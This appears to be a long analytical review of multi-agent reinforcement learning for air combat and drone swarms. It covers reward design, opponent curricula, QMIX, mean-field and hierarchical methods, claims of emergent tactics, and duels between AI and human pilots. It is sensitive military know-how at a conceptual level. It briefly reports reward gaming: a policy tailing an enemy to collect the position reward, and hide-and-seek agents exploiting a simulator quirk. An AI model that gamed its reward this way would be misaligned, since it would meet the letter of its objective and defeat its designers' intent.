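When a missile takes a long time to arrive, it is hard to train a policy to link the hit to the decision to fire. In *UAV Formation Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Decision Based on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Shi and Zhou (2026) solved this by moving the reward for a hit back to the step at which the aircraft launched. They report a win rate above 75 percent and much faster learning. They also describe a MAPPO version with expert rules on the distance, altitude and timing of a launch, so that part of the decision to fire follows rules people can read.

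In experiments at Northwestern Polytechnical University, *Tactical intent-driven autonomous air combat behavior generation method* (2025) found that combining a rare reward for the outcome with frequent rewards along the way can harm the policy. ACE-MAPPO combines rewards in this way. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An air combat maneuver decision-making approach using coupled reward*, found that poorly chosen reward weights slow learning and hurt performance, and got better results by tying angle and distance together in the reward. Li and colleagues also combine the two, by multiplying them.

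Writing the frequent rewards takes aviation expertise that is hard to get, according to *Air combat joint strategy learning based on a dual loop framework* (2026). The program can learn these rewards instead, as Zheng, Xin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Asynchronous hierarchical deep reinforcement learning with learnable reward shaping*, a study of many-against-many air combat with very little communication. This saves expert time, but it leaves a reviewer with less to read because people no longer write all of the incentives.

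Each added term also gives the policy another opportunity to earn reward in an unintended way, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out for language models. In ACE-MAPPO's formula, an aircraft that follows an enemy closely without shooting it down keeps collecting the position reward. At the maximum rate, it would need 750 steps to match the reward for a victory, before discounting, so the incentive to do this is probably small, but a larger position weight would make it significant.

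### Two teams and nobody else

The simulation contains only Blue, Red and their missiles, with no airliners, neutral aircraft or people on the ground. No term in the reward formula concerns bystanders, and adding a penalty for hitting them wouldn't teach the policy to spare them, because the simulation has none to hit.

The inputs have the same gap. Six of the nineteen numbers describe "the nearest enemy", so the simulator identifies the enemy before the policy acts. In a real aircraft, some other system or a person would have to do that. If an airliner were misidentified as the nearest enemy, the policy would receive six ordinary-looking numbers with no sign of the mistake.

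Sun and Tan's more elaborate simulator, BVR Sim, has a longer list of rewards, including terms for survival, speed, safe altitude, evading missiles and avoiding duplicate launches. It has no term for bystanders, and a research simulator built to compare learning methods has little need for one. Anyone adapting a policy from such a simulator for real use would have to add bystanders to the simulation and retrain the policy, or place external limits on its actions.

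### Choosing the enemies

Every training battle also needs an opponent. Li and colleagues start with a pool of one, a hand-written expert program from their own laboratory. As training goes on, they add copies of the Blue policy to the pool, which holds up to 50 opponents.

The program gives each opponent a difficulty score, which is its win rate against the hand-written expert, and mostly picks opponents near a target difficulty. Every 20 episodes, it tests the current policy in battles against the expert. If Blue wins more than half of them, the program adds a copy of Blue's policy to the pool and raises the target by 0.01, up to a maximum of 0.8. Raising the target from 0.3 to 0.8, for example, would take at least 1,000 episodes. When the pool is full, the program first discards opponents that are much too easy or too hard for the current policy.

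Matching the opponent to the learner's skill makes sense because a learner that always loses or always wins gets little information about which of its choices were better. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the same reason for not drawing past opponents in proportion to how often they appeared.

The difficulty score is the weak point, because a single number cannot rank opponents whose strategies beat one another in a circle. An opponent that does poorly against the laboratory's expert might still beat the current Blue policy, but the program would treat it as easy. The pool is also less varied than its size suggests. All the opponents added during training descend from the same policy and choose from the same ten commands, so Blue may never meet an enemy that fights very differently.

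Other air combat studies have used simpler training schedules. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes four fixed levels, from enemies that choose targets at random to enemies that use a mixture of policies from an earlier stage of self-play. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) describes training each new generation against all earlier ones until the new generation's reward stops rising. *Dynamic and adaptive learning for autonomous decision making* reports that researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology adjusted the opponent's difficulty to the learner's current performance.

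Training against a pool of stored copies doesn't always help. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents that played only against their current selves won 43.5 percent of games against the strongest scripted player, compared with 40.6 percent for agents that played against stored copies. The stored copies were more varied but less challenging opponents. The gap is small, and air combat may differ from card games in this respect, but the result is a reason to measure the benefit of a pool in each case, as the Tsinghua and Zhejiang researchers did for their two drones.

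### What the battles showed

Over 2,500 training episodes, ACE-MAPPO's win rate rose quickly, with large swings, and settled near 0.9 after about 1,000. A rate that high means the opponents in the pool were mostly weaker than Blue, since Blue would have won only about half its battles against opponents that really matched its ability. This is likely when many of the opponents are Blue's own earlier versions.

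After training, Li and colleagues tested the policy in 1,000 battles against each of four other methods, from random starting positions. These were ordinary MAPPO; its variant RMAPPO; IPPO, the version in which the critic receives only one aircraft's observations; and EMARL, which relies on evolutionary search. ACE-MAPPO clearly beat all four, by the widest margin against IPPO.

A thousand battles are enough to estimate a win rate to within about three percentage points, so luck in the starting positions doesn't explain the result. Luck in training might explain some of it, because battles between two finished policies don't measure how much results vary from one training run to another. In one of the hardest StarCraft battles that Yu and colleagues tried, MAPPO's median win rate was 84 percent, with a standard deviation of 34 points over six training runs, so the same method can evidently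 produce a strong team in one run and a poor one in the next.

The comparison of learning speed is harder to accept. The rival methods faced the same selection of opponents and used the same core settings, and ACE-MAPPO improved fastest per episode. But its evolutionary search also runs six policies through ten battles each every 20 episodes, which adds about 7,500 battles to the 2,500 that the episode count includes. Ordinary MAPPO doesn't get this extra experience. The search may be worth the extra computation, but a chart with episodes along the bottom doesn't show most of it.

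Li and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing one part of the method at a time to see what each contributes. The policy was slower to start winning without the evolutionary search, and its win rate rose more slowly without prioritized replay, which lets the program learn again from its most informative past battles.

The version without the curriculum trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty, yet it also reached a high win rate. The researchers attribute this mainly to overfitting, meaning that the policy had learned to beat one particular strategy rather than to fight well in general. They are probably right, since policies trained against a narrow set of opponents showed the same weakness in the chase experiment with two real drones. But the training curves alone can't prove it, because the versions with and without the curriculum faced different opponents. A direct test would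 have both versions fight opponents that neither had met.

Lv, Wang and colleagues at the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an came closer to such a test in *An Autonomous Decision-making Method for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*. They built ten expert systems with clearly different tactics and had their trained agent fight them. The ten systems still cover only tactics their programmers thought of, but an agent is less likely to beat all ten with a single trick than to beat one.

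In the battle that Li and colleagues chose to illustrate, the Blue aircraft avoided Red's missiles at long range, turned back toward the enemy, and then fired from close range. Each stage corresponds to a term in the reward, so this is roughly the behavior the reward was designed to encourage. How much the two aircraft cooperated is less clear, since two aircraft that ignored each other could fly the same sequence. The researchers plan to study how well the method carries over from simulation to reality, and to extend it to more aircraft and to formations.

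## What changes when the team grows to a swarm?

The two aircraft in the Institute of Automation's study choose from ten commands each, so at every step they have 100 possible joint actions, or combinations of one choice per team member. Five such aircraft have 10⁵ (100,000) joint actions, and a hundred have 10¹⁰⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

The number of joint actions causes no problem in flight, because each drone still picks from its own ten commands. During training, however, no program can rate 10¹⁰⁰ joint actions one at a time. If a hundred drones share one reward for winning, the program must also work out which of them helped, since a drone that fled gets the same reward as the one that made the kill. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

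The policy's inputs grow too, though more slowly. In *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues at Beihang University gave each simulated drone three numbers about every teammate. A drone therefore takes in 39 numbers in a team of ten and 159 in a team of fifty, while the number of pairs that could collide rises from 45 to 1,225.

Researchers keep training manageable mainly by splitting the team's value into individual shares, replacing a drone's neighbors with their average, or dividing the decisions into levels.

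### Sharing out the credit

QMIX is a widely used way of splitting the value. It works with the action value, written Q, which is the discounted future reward to expect after a given action in a given situation. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a network that scores the agent's own actions, using only what that agent has observed. A "mixing network" then combines the agents' scores into one estimate for the team:

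Q_tot = f(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ; s), with ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

Here s is the full state of the simulated battle. The condition on the right, monotonicity, means that raising one agent's score can never lower the team's estimate. The program enforces it by keeping the mixing network's weights at zero or above.

Thanks to this condition, the best joint action is simply every agent's own highest-scoring action. For a hundred drones with ten actions each, the program compares 1,000 scores instead of 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Training repeats four steps:

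1. Each agent takes its highest-scoring action, or now and then a random one.
2. The program stores the battle and draws a batch of stored battles.
3. At each step of those battles, the mixing network turns the agents' scores into Q_tot.
4. The program compares Q_tot with a target, y = r + γ max Q_tot(next step), and adjusts all the networks to shrink (y − Q_tot)².

The correction in step 4 passes back through the mixing network to each agent, dividing the credit among them. After training, engineers can discard the mixing network, and each agent acts on its own scores.

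The price is that some kinds of teamwork don't fit. Take a payoff table from Rashid and colleagues, and suppose that its two actions are holding back and attacking:

| | Drone 2 holds back | Drone 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Drone 1 attacks | 1 | 8 |

Drone 1 should attack if Drone 2 attacks and hold back otherwise. But Drone 1's network gives "attack" a single score, which can't be both higher and lower than the score for "hold back". QMIX therefore can't represent this table exactly, nor any other situation in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. Examples include a pincer attack and two pursuers who succeed only if one goes left and the other right. Amato also warns that the true team value may not split into individual agents' scores in this way.

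An inexact estimate can still lead to the right choice, and in this example QMIX finds the joint attack worth 8. But Rashid and colleagues cite work by Mahajan and colleagues showing that the restriction can keep QMIX from learning the best policy, and that more random exploration makes this worse.

QMIX had the highest average win rate of the methods compared on 14 small StarCraft II battles, the largest of which pitted 27 learning agents against 30 enemies. The other methods included agents that learned independently and an older method that adds up the agents' scores. As in the StarCraft tests of MAPPO, the enemies all followed a script.

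Wang and colleagues avoided the credit assignment problem by giving every drone its own reward. A defender earns 10 points for intercepting the attacker assigned to it, plus 10 for each unit of distance it closes. It loses 0.01 per step and 0.03 for each teammate inside its safety distance. But a drone earns nothing for helping a teammate whose attacker is getting past, so any cooperation that training produces is mostly collision avoidance.

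### Averaging the neighbors

In mean-field learning, a drone responds to the average of its neighbors' actions instead of to each neighbor. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a collaboration between University College London and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, borrowed the idea from physics, where it simplifies the behavior of many interacting particles. For agent j with Nⱼ neighbors:

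Qⱼ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ Qⱼ(s, aⱼ, āⱼ), where āⱼ = (1/Nⱼ) Σₖ aₖ

With ten commands, the average āⱼ is a list of ten fractions, such as 60 percent flying straight, 30 percent turning left and 10 percent firing. The list is the same length for five neighbors as for a hundred.

Training goes around in a loop. The program averages the neighbors' latest actions, each agent chooses a response to its average, and those responses change the averages. After each round the program updates its estimates:

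Qⱼ ← (1 − α)Qⱼ + α[rⱼ + γvⱼ(s′)]

where α is a small learning rate and vⱼ(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. Suppose that an estimate is 0.82, the agent earns a reward of 2, no later steps follow and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 2, or about 0.94.

The approximation works because the neighbors' deviations from their average add up to zero, which removes the largest part of the error. The remaining errors also tend to cancel, provided the agents are alike and affect one another only locally.

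Yang and colleagues tested mean-field learning with two armies of 64 agents on a grid, where each agent could move or attack a nearby square. They trained each method through 2,000 rounds of self-play, then pitted the methods against one another. Mean-field Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning, and the methods ranked the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents. However, a mean-field actor-critic method did far worse than independent Q-learning, so averaging evidently can't make up for a learning method that suits the game badly.

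An average doesn't show which neighbor did what. If nine teammates fly straight and one dives, the average is 90 percent straight and 10 percent diving, whether the diver is 500 meters away or about to hit the drone. Averaging headings can be worse, because the result may be a direction that no neighbor is flying. If half the neighbors turn 90 degrees left and half turn 90 degrees right, their average heading is straight ahead.

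Several Chinese groups have tried to fix this. *Adaptive mean field multi-agent reinforcement learning*, from Xi'an Jiaotong University, points out that the plain average treats every neighbor's influence as equal and tiny, though a few neighbors may matter much more than the rest. In *Weighted mean field reinforcement learning for large-scale UAV swarm confrontation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used attention, a learned weighting, to make some neighbors count more in the average. Their drones send one another their actions and observations, which extends what each can see but makes the tactic depend on radio links.

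Swarms that mix drone types are harder still. Jiao, Fu and colleagues note in *Collaborative decision-making for UAV swarm confrontation based on reinforcement learning* that existing methods mainly suit swarms of identical drones. *DAFRL* (2026), from the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, gives each type of drone its own learned weight, which changes with the surroundings. This improved efficiency and stability in simulated battles between a red and a blue swarm.

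The perimeter-defense study by Wang and colleagues at Beihang shows how much such repairs can contribute. Teams of 10, 20, 30 and 50 defenders protected a dome-shaped zone against equal numbers of attackers, in three dimensions and with wind. The 16 types of defender included some that steered by rate of turn and others that steered by heading, so a raw average of their actions would have meant little. The researchers trained a network to translate every action into a common code of four numbers, and averaged the codes. They also used attention to select the most relevant 30 percent of the team, or six drones in a team of 20.

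With 20 defenders, an older mean-field method had an interception success rate of 42.1 percent. Adding the common code alone raised this to 42.9 percent, adding attention alone to 57.8 percent, and adding both to 65.8 percent. Most of the gain thus came from attention, which lets each defender ignore most of its teammates. Every method had fewer successes and more collisions as the teams grew.

The attackers didn't learn. Each headed at top speed for the best point to break through, and a cleverer enemy might well have done better. A standard assignment algorithm, rather than a learned policy, gave each defender its target.

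Wang and colleagues also tested the method on Crazyflies, which are palm-sized quadrotors, with two defenders against two attackers in a 2-by-2-meter arena. It succeeded 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 98.7 percent for drones trained independently. The similar results aren't surprising, because each drone in a team of two has only one neighbor, so there is only one action to average. The flights therefore couldn't test averaging, but they showed that the policy could run on real aircraft under motion capture.

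### Dividing the decisions

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides control of a swarm much as armies have long managed large numbers of troops, with one level choosing objectives and another carrying them out. For example, an upper policy decides which enemy each drone should chase, and a lower policy flies the drone until the next decision.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Confrontation with High Uncertainty*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) from Beihang and the Beijing Institute of Technology tested this on a flat 40-by-20-meter field with four moving obstacles. Pursuers guard a target point against an equal number of faster evaders. Each pursuer can catch only one evader because it stops moving after the catch. The pursuers win if they catch more than half of the evaders or if the evaders fail to reach the target in time.

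The upper policy assigns the pursuers one after another. Twenty pursuers and twenty evaders allow 20²⁰ possible sets of assignments, about 10²⁶, but the policy makes only twenty choices among twenty options. Part of its reward is the amount that each assignment adds to the estimated chance of a capture. For one pursuer, that estimate is

q = ρ / (ρ + d)

where ρ is the pursuer's capture radius and d its distance from the evader. Several pursuers on the same evader have a joint chance of 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

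Suppose one pursuer with a radius of 1 meter is already chasing an evader 1 meter away, so q is 0.5. A second pursuer at the same distance would raise the chance to 0.75, a gain of 0.25. Sending it instead after an evader 2 meters away that no one is chasing would gain 0.33, so this part of the reward favors spreading out if both evaders are equally fast. The formula gives faster evaders more weight. The upper policy also receives the rewards that the lower one earns, so it can learn which assignments work in practice.

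The lower policy sets a pursuer's speed and direction. Its inputs describe the pursuer, its assigned evader, its nearest teammate and the nearest obstacle, and the number of inputs stays the same however large the swarm is.

After a number of steps, the upper policy assigns the targets afresh. A set of neural networks predicts what will happen in the meantime, and the more uncertain the prediction, the sooner the next assignment comes:

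H = ⌊H_base − ωV⌋

Here H is the number of steps until then, V is the variance of the prediction, and ω is a weight. The program keeps H between a minimum and a maximum. In the trials, assignments came more often in the middle of the battle, when the pursuers met evaders and obstacles.

Wu and colleagues trained the two policies separately, then together, and compared the result with four other methods. The table gives the percentage of battles each method won, out of 100 battles at each size. For the largest battle, the two-level method used policies trained with 20 on each side.

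| Method | 10 against 10 | 20 against 20 | 35 against 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level learning | 94 | 87 | 83 |
| Heuristic modeled on animal groups | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Expert rules | 86 | 72 | 62 |
| Learning without levels | 77 | 69 | 65 |
| Game theory | 69 | 68 | 60 |

The benefit of using two levels is clearest against ordinary multi-agent learning, which the two-level method beat by 17 to 21 points at each of six team sizes. It beat the strongest hand-designed method by only seven or eight points. With 100 battles, a gap that small could be luck at one team size, but it appeared at all six. With 35 on each side, the two-level method took 4 seconds of computing per battle, compared with 89 for the animal-inspired heuristic.

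These win rates aren't comparable with the interception rates from the perimeter-defense study, because a team can win here while letting nearly half of the evaders through. All the evaders also followed the same script, moving toward the target point and away from pursuers, obstacles and one another. The trained policy may have overfitted to that script.

Kong, Zhou and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University divided dogfighting into three sub-tasks and trained a policy for each through self-play in *Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-aircraft close-range air combat* (2023). An upper policy then picks an enemy and one of the three learned sub-tactics for each aircraft. The sub-policies are recurrent, so they carry memory from one step to the next. The formations cooperated effectively in both even and uneven fights. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning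 from competitive self-play for dual-aircraft formation air combat* (2023) applied the same approach to pairs of aircraft. Wu and colleagues describe Kong and colleagues' method as successful among a few aircraft, so it is closer to formation flying than to a swarm.

Another option is to divide the swarm into groups. *A Bio-Inspired Decision-Making Method of UAV Swarm for Attack-Defense Confrontation* does this and has the drones learn to choose among actions modeled on animal behavior, combining written rules with learning. In simulation, a swarm of 12 intercepted the enemy more than 91 percent of the time when the enemy's maximum acceleration was no more than 2.5 times the swarm's.

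### How many drones, and did they fly?

| Study | Learning agents in simulation | Opponents | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-MAPPO, Institute of Automation | 2 | Expert program and earlier copies | None |
| Rashid and colleagues | Up to 27 | Game script | None |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 to 256 per side | Teams trained by other methods | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 to 50 | Attackers flying to the best breach point | 2 against 2 small quadrotors, flown indoors |
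| Wu and colleagues | 10 to 20 in training, up to 35 in tests | Scripted evaders | 3 against 3 robots, no flight reported |

The largest teams operated in the simplest environment, a grid on which agents have no momentum and can't crash. In environments with wind and three dimensions, the largest team has 50 agents, well below the 96 and 200 drones that state television has credited to a single operator. In both physical tests, a motion-capture system supplied the positions. In Wu and colleagues' test, a ground system also sent movement commands to the three robots, so they weren't making their own decisions from what they could sense.

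### What a commander can read

Splitting the policy into levels leaves the most useful record. The upper policy outputs a list of who chases whom, and a person can read it, log it, or have other software reject an entry before a drone acts on it. Wu and colleagues present their work as a step toward interpretable AI. But the list doesn't include the reasons for the assignments, and it changes quickly. One fixed interval they tried for comparison was 16 steps. At that rate, a 300-step battle with twenty pursuers contains more than 350 individual assignments, too many for a person to approve one by one in a fast fight. The upper policy also works from the whole team's assignments. Sharing these in a real swarm requires communication, so jamming could cut off both the source of the assignments and the commander's view of them.

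QMIX gives each drone a score for every action, so an engineer can see that a drone attacked because "attack" scored 8 and "hold back" scored 5. But the scores only rank that drone's options. Rashid and colleagues point out that an individual score doesn't by itself estimate any expected reward, so the 8 doesn't measure the drone's contribution to the team's success. To trace how training divided credit among the drones, an investigator would also need the mixing network and the full state of the simulated battles, neither of which has to be on board in flight.

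Averaging neighbors' actions makes a single drone's action hardest to trace, because many different combinations produce the same average. Attention weights recover some of the detail. Wang and colleagues found that their largest weights mostly went to teammates that were nearby or heading the same way, which makes sense for avoiding collisions. But only the critic uses the weights in their method. The policy that flies the drone takes in the raw observations of all its teammates, so a commander could not use the weights to explain why a drone had turned.

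## In what sense do new tactics emerge?

Several Chinese papers on air combat report that tactics "emerged" during training. This can mean that a group does something none of its members were told to do, that the result surprised the designers, or that the tactic is better than what human experts know. A tactic can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. For example, drones that follow a few simple rules can form a flock that no single rule describes, but designers expect this result and pilots learn no new tactics from it.

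The difference matters to a commander. If a tactic is a property of the group, a commander can't foresee it by watching one drone. If it surprised the designers, they have already failed once to predict what the swarm would do. If it is better than the experts' own tactics, the experts a commander would normally consult may misjudge it.

In the strict sense, an emergent tactic is one that a group learns and that no reward term or rule directly describes. The evader's dash behind its pursuer in the Tsinghua and Zhejiang experiment doesn't qualify, because it was one drone's tactic and the reward already favored staying out of view.

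### The hide-and-seek precedent

The best-known earlier case is a hide-and-seek experiment that OpenAI published in 2019. Teams of simulated hiders and seekers played in a small world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost one otherwise. The seekers' score was the reverse. Neither team earned points directly for using the boxes or ramps.

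Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the barricades. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could reach them. The seekers responded by climbing onto a box and riding it to the shelter, and finally the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well.

The shelters are good evidence of group behavior, since the hiders built them as a team and no reward term described them. The box riding also surprised the researchers, who hadn't known that their simulator allowed it. It relied on a quirk that let an agent propel itself while standing on a box and holding on to it, which doesn't work with a real box. A surprising air combat tactic could also be a discovery about the simulator rather than about air combat, for example if it exploits an error in how a simulated missile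 turns.

### Measuring a flock

Some PLA researchers have tried to quantify emergence. In *A Mechanism for Identifying and Suppressing the Emergent Flocking Behaviors*, Liu, He and colleagues (2019) took the position of a defender who wants to know when an attacking swarm is forming. The defender sees the drones' positions but knows nothing about the network that connects them. The team included researchers from the PLA's Army Engineering University and Naval Command College.

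The simulated drones follow three rules: keep away from neighbors, stay close to the group, and match the neighbors' velocity. To detect the flock that results, Liu and colleagues divide the sky into equal blocks and compare where the swarm is at two different times:

D = 1 − Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the swarm in block i at the two times. D is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no block in common.

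Suppose there are only four blocks and each starts with 25 percent of the drones. The table shows D for several later positions.

| Later share of the swarm in each block | D |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.11 |
| 90%, 10%, 0%, 0% | 0.37 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 |

Liu and colleagues suggest 0.25 as the threshold for detecting that a flock is forming, a value they say has to come from experience. In this example, the last two rows would trigger the alarm. Their actual method first replaces each drone's position with a probability distribution over nearby points, so a drone near the edge of a block counts partly toward the next block.

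In the main simulation, several dozen drones took off 100 km from their target. The measure D started to rise after about 10 seconds and leveled off once the formation was stable. Two older measures based on entropy, or the degree of disorder, did not detect the flocking.

Defenders detect the flock so they can jam its radio links at the right moment. Jamming that began after 5 seconds kept the flock from forming, but the scattered drones would take more jammers to suppress. Jamming that began after 55 seconds was too late to break up the formation, but it stopped the drones from sharing information for a coordinated attack. When the jamming reached only some of the drones, the rest formed a new flock.

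D depends only on positions, so it can't show where a pattern came from. Twenty drones that each follow a separate written flight plan into the same block produce the same D as twenty that flock there. If half the swarm acts as decoys and the two halves then swap roles without changing blocks, D stays at 0 even though the tactic has changed. D also doesn't measure how surprising a pattern is. Liu and colleagues describe flocking as group behavior the swarm's designers want, and the drones they tested followed written rules rather than a trained policy.

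### Two claims of new tactics

Learned tactics need different evidence, and two Chinese papers make the most direct claims about them. In *Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Tactics Auto-Generation by Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Piao and colleagues argued that for a long time pilots could discover effective long-range tactics only in actual combat, which few ever experience. A simulator would let a program fight as often as needed.

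The agents learned from scratch through self-play, without examples of human fights. Training was end-to-end, shaping the whole path from observation to action. The simulator was apparently WUKONG, a closed research tool that *BVR Gym* (2024) lists in its comparison of simulators. Gorton and colleagues group the study with two related ones, by Sun and Han and their colleagues, as multi-agent work in which neural networks control both maneuvers and weapons.

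Piao and colleagues rewarded the agent for key events during a fight as well as for winning. They describe these event rewards as "sparse but objective", in contrast to formulas that score an aircraft's position at every step. For example, an agent rewarded for surviving a missile has to find out for itself how to do so.

They report that "multiple valuable air combat tactical behaviors emerged progressively". This supports the claim that useful tactics can appear without anyone demonstrating them, but it doesn't show that the tactics were new to pilots. The abstract doesn't name them, and an agent that learns from scratch can spend a long time rediscovering what pilots learn in training.

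Sun, Piao and colleagues (2021) went further in *Multi-agent hierarchical policy gradient for Air Combat Tactics emergence via self-play*, aiming to avoid relying on aviation experts. Their method, MAHPG, also trains through self-play but splits decisions between levels of a network. This helps with hybrid actions, in which an aircraft must both choose between options, such as whether to fire, and set a quantity, such as how hard to turn.

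MAHPG outperformed leading air combat methods in both attack and defense. Sun and colleagues also report that it adapted to changes in the opponent's tactics, and that new strategies emerged that "surpass the level of experts".

The evidence for that last claim is thin. The abstract reports an advantage over other methods, but it doesn't name the new strategies or say which experts they surpassed, or by what measure. Beating other programs doesn't show that the strategies surpass experts, since even a program built on experts' rules contains only what the experts managed to write down. A convincing test would let experienced pilots study the new strategies and then fight against them, because a trick that works once may fail when the opponent expects it.

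Self-play makes this harder to judge because agents are usually compared with their own earlier versions. In *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat*, the third generation of agents won the illustrated fights against earlier generations and flew more smoothly. The agents improved, but the first generation wasn't expert, so the third could be far better than the first and still worse than a good pilot.

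*Discovering Expert-Level Air Combat Knowledge via Deep Excitatory-Inhibitory Factorized Reinforcement Learning* (Piao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, makes a weaker claim, describing its discovered tactics as "comparable to human experts' knowledge". Sun co-wrote it, as did researchers from SADRI, the Shenyang institute that designs fighters for the PLA. The paper isn't a retraction, since it uses a different method and also refers to earlier AI as having gone beyond human level. But "comparable" is a more plausible description of what such training has produced.

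Research groups mostly build their own simulators, so a laboratory without the original simulator can't easily check whether another group's tactic works or merely exploits some feature of the simulated missiles. Gorton and colleagues found that no simulation system in their survey appeared in more than three studies.

### New sequences of old moves

Training can only produce combinations of the ten commands available to the Institute of Automation's aircraft, but a run of just 20 decisions has 10²⁰ possible sequences. Most are useless or barely differ from one another, but nobody could have examined them all in advance.

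Piao, Yang and colleagues nevertheless argue that expert-made lists of maneuvers make tactics too uniform and leave an aircraft vulnerable to an opponent that does something new. They also object to making decisions at fixed intervals, since the best moment to act may fall between two decisions.

The program learns when to decide as well as what to do, and it breaks maneuvers into components that it can recombine. This increased its coverage of the space of possible tactics 2.85-fold, and it won 62 percent of its fights against leading algorithms. The win rate matters because coverage measures only variety, and a program could increase it by finding new tactics that lose.

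The reward also limits how new a tactic can be. The Institute of Automation's aircraft roughly followed the behavior their reward formula scored highly, so only the way they achieved it can be a discovery.

In *Air combat intelligent decision-making method based on self-play and deep reinforcement learning*, Shan and Zhang (2024) built pilots' knowledge into their agent's observations, actions and rewards. During self-play, the agent developed strategies similar to pilots' "single/double loop" tactics. These are probably what English-speaking pilots call one-circle and two-circle fights. After two aircraft pass head-on, they can both turn toward the same side and meet again around roughly one circle, or turn toward opposite sides and fly two separate circles.

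The resemblance suggests that the simulator models the basic geometry of a turning fight correctly. It is weaker evidence that self-play finds good tactics unaided, because the design already included so much of what pilots know. Shan and Zhang's agent won more than 70 percent of its fights against one trained without self-play, so self-play evidently made it better at using those tactics, whether or not it found any new ones.

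Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the agent even more help in *知识数据协同的多对手智能空中博弈策略设计* by starting its training from strategies that experts had written. The agent then doesn't have to discover the basics by chance, but its final tactics are more likely to resemble the experts' strategies.

### Duels with pilots

Fights against people test more directly whether a program surpasses experts. The best-known Chinese case is that of Fang Guoyu, an experienced PLA Air Force pilot who had won an air combat contest. In June 2021, the PLA's official newspaper reported that he had lost to an AI opponent in a simulator.

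The AI opponent learned from data it gathered in each session with pilots. It was easy to beat at first, but Fang later beat it only narrowly, using a carefully planned tactic. In the next session, the AI defeated Fang with the same tactic, according to TWZ's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights*, which relays an account in the state-run Global Times.

In this account, the program copied the winning tactic from an expert rather than inventing it. It learned the tactic quickly and perhaps flew it better than the expert did. The account comes entirely from state media. Tate notes in *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training* that the newspaper gave no details of the scenarios, though the context suggests close-range maneuvering.

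*Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat based on reinforcement learning* (Yang, Shan and Zhang, 2025) is a study from Northwestern Polytechnical University, though Shan is affiliated with a numbered PLA unit in Xi'an. It describes an agent trained to fly a simulated F-16 using publicly available aerodynamic data. The agent has a form of memory, so its decisions can depend on what happened earlier in the fight.

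Yang, Shan and Zhang built expert strategies into the training but also added curiosity rewards, a common way to encourage an agent to explore unfamiliar situations. The agent won over 90 percent of its fights against agents trained with classical single-agent methods. It then fought people on a 3D visual platform and won over 75 percent of the time on average.

The agent's flight paths stayed close to those of human pilots. A program can therefore beat people without inventing a tactic, presumably by judging distances and timing its turns more precisely. The abstract doesn't give the number or skill of the human opponents, and winning three fights in four would mean much less against students new to the simulator than against squadron instructors.

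*Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test, the real-flight duel between an AI and a person on the ground, each controlling a small fixed-wing drone. The human dived, apparently to lure the AI into crashing, but the AI moved into position to ambush the other drone when it pulled up. The human also tried a "rolling scissors", a sudden slowdown and change of course meant to make a pursuer overshoot. The team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds because the human couldn't shake off the AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*.

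This shows that a trained policy can outfly a person outside a simulator, at least in one fight between small drones. The fight doesn't show a new tactic, because waiting for a diving opponent to pull up is an obvious response. The person on the ground also lacked a pilot's view and sense of motion, and so was probably easier for the AI to beat than a pilot in a cockpit would have been.

An American contest comes closer to showing an unfamiliar style of fighting. In August 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The agent won by maneuvering hard from the start to take gunshots at high angles, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. Such shots can bring two aircraft dangerously close, but a collision in a simulator hurts no one. TWZ reports that pilots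 and other experts later questioned how much the result meant for real combat.

These duels were all one-on-one, and a program that is good at turning fights may still be poor at dividing targets among fifty drones.

### Experts as forecasters

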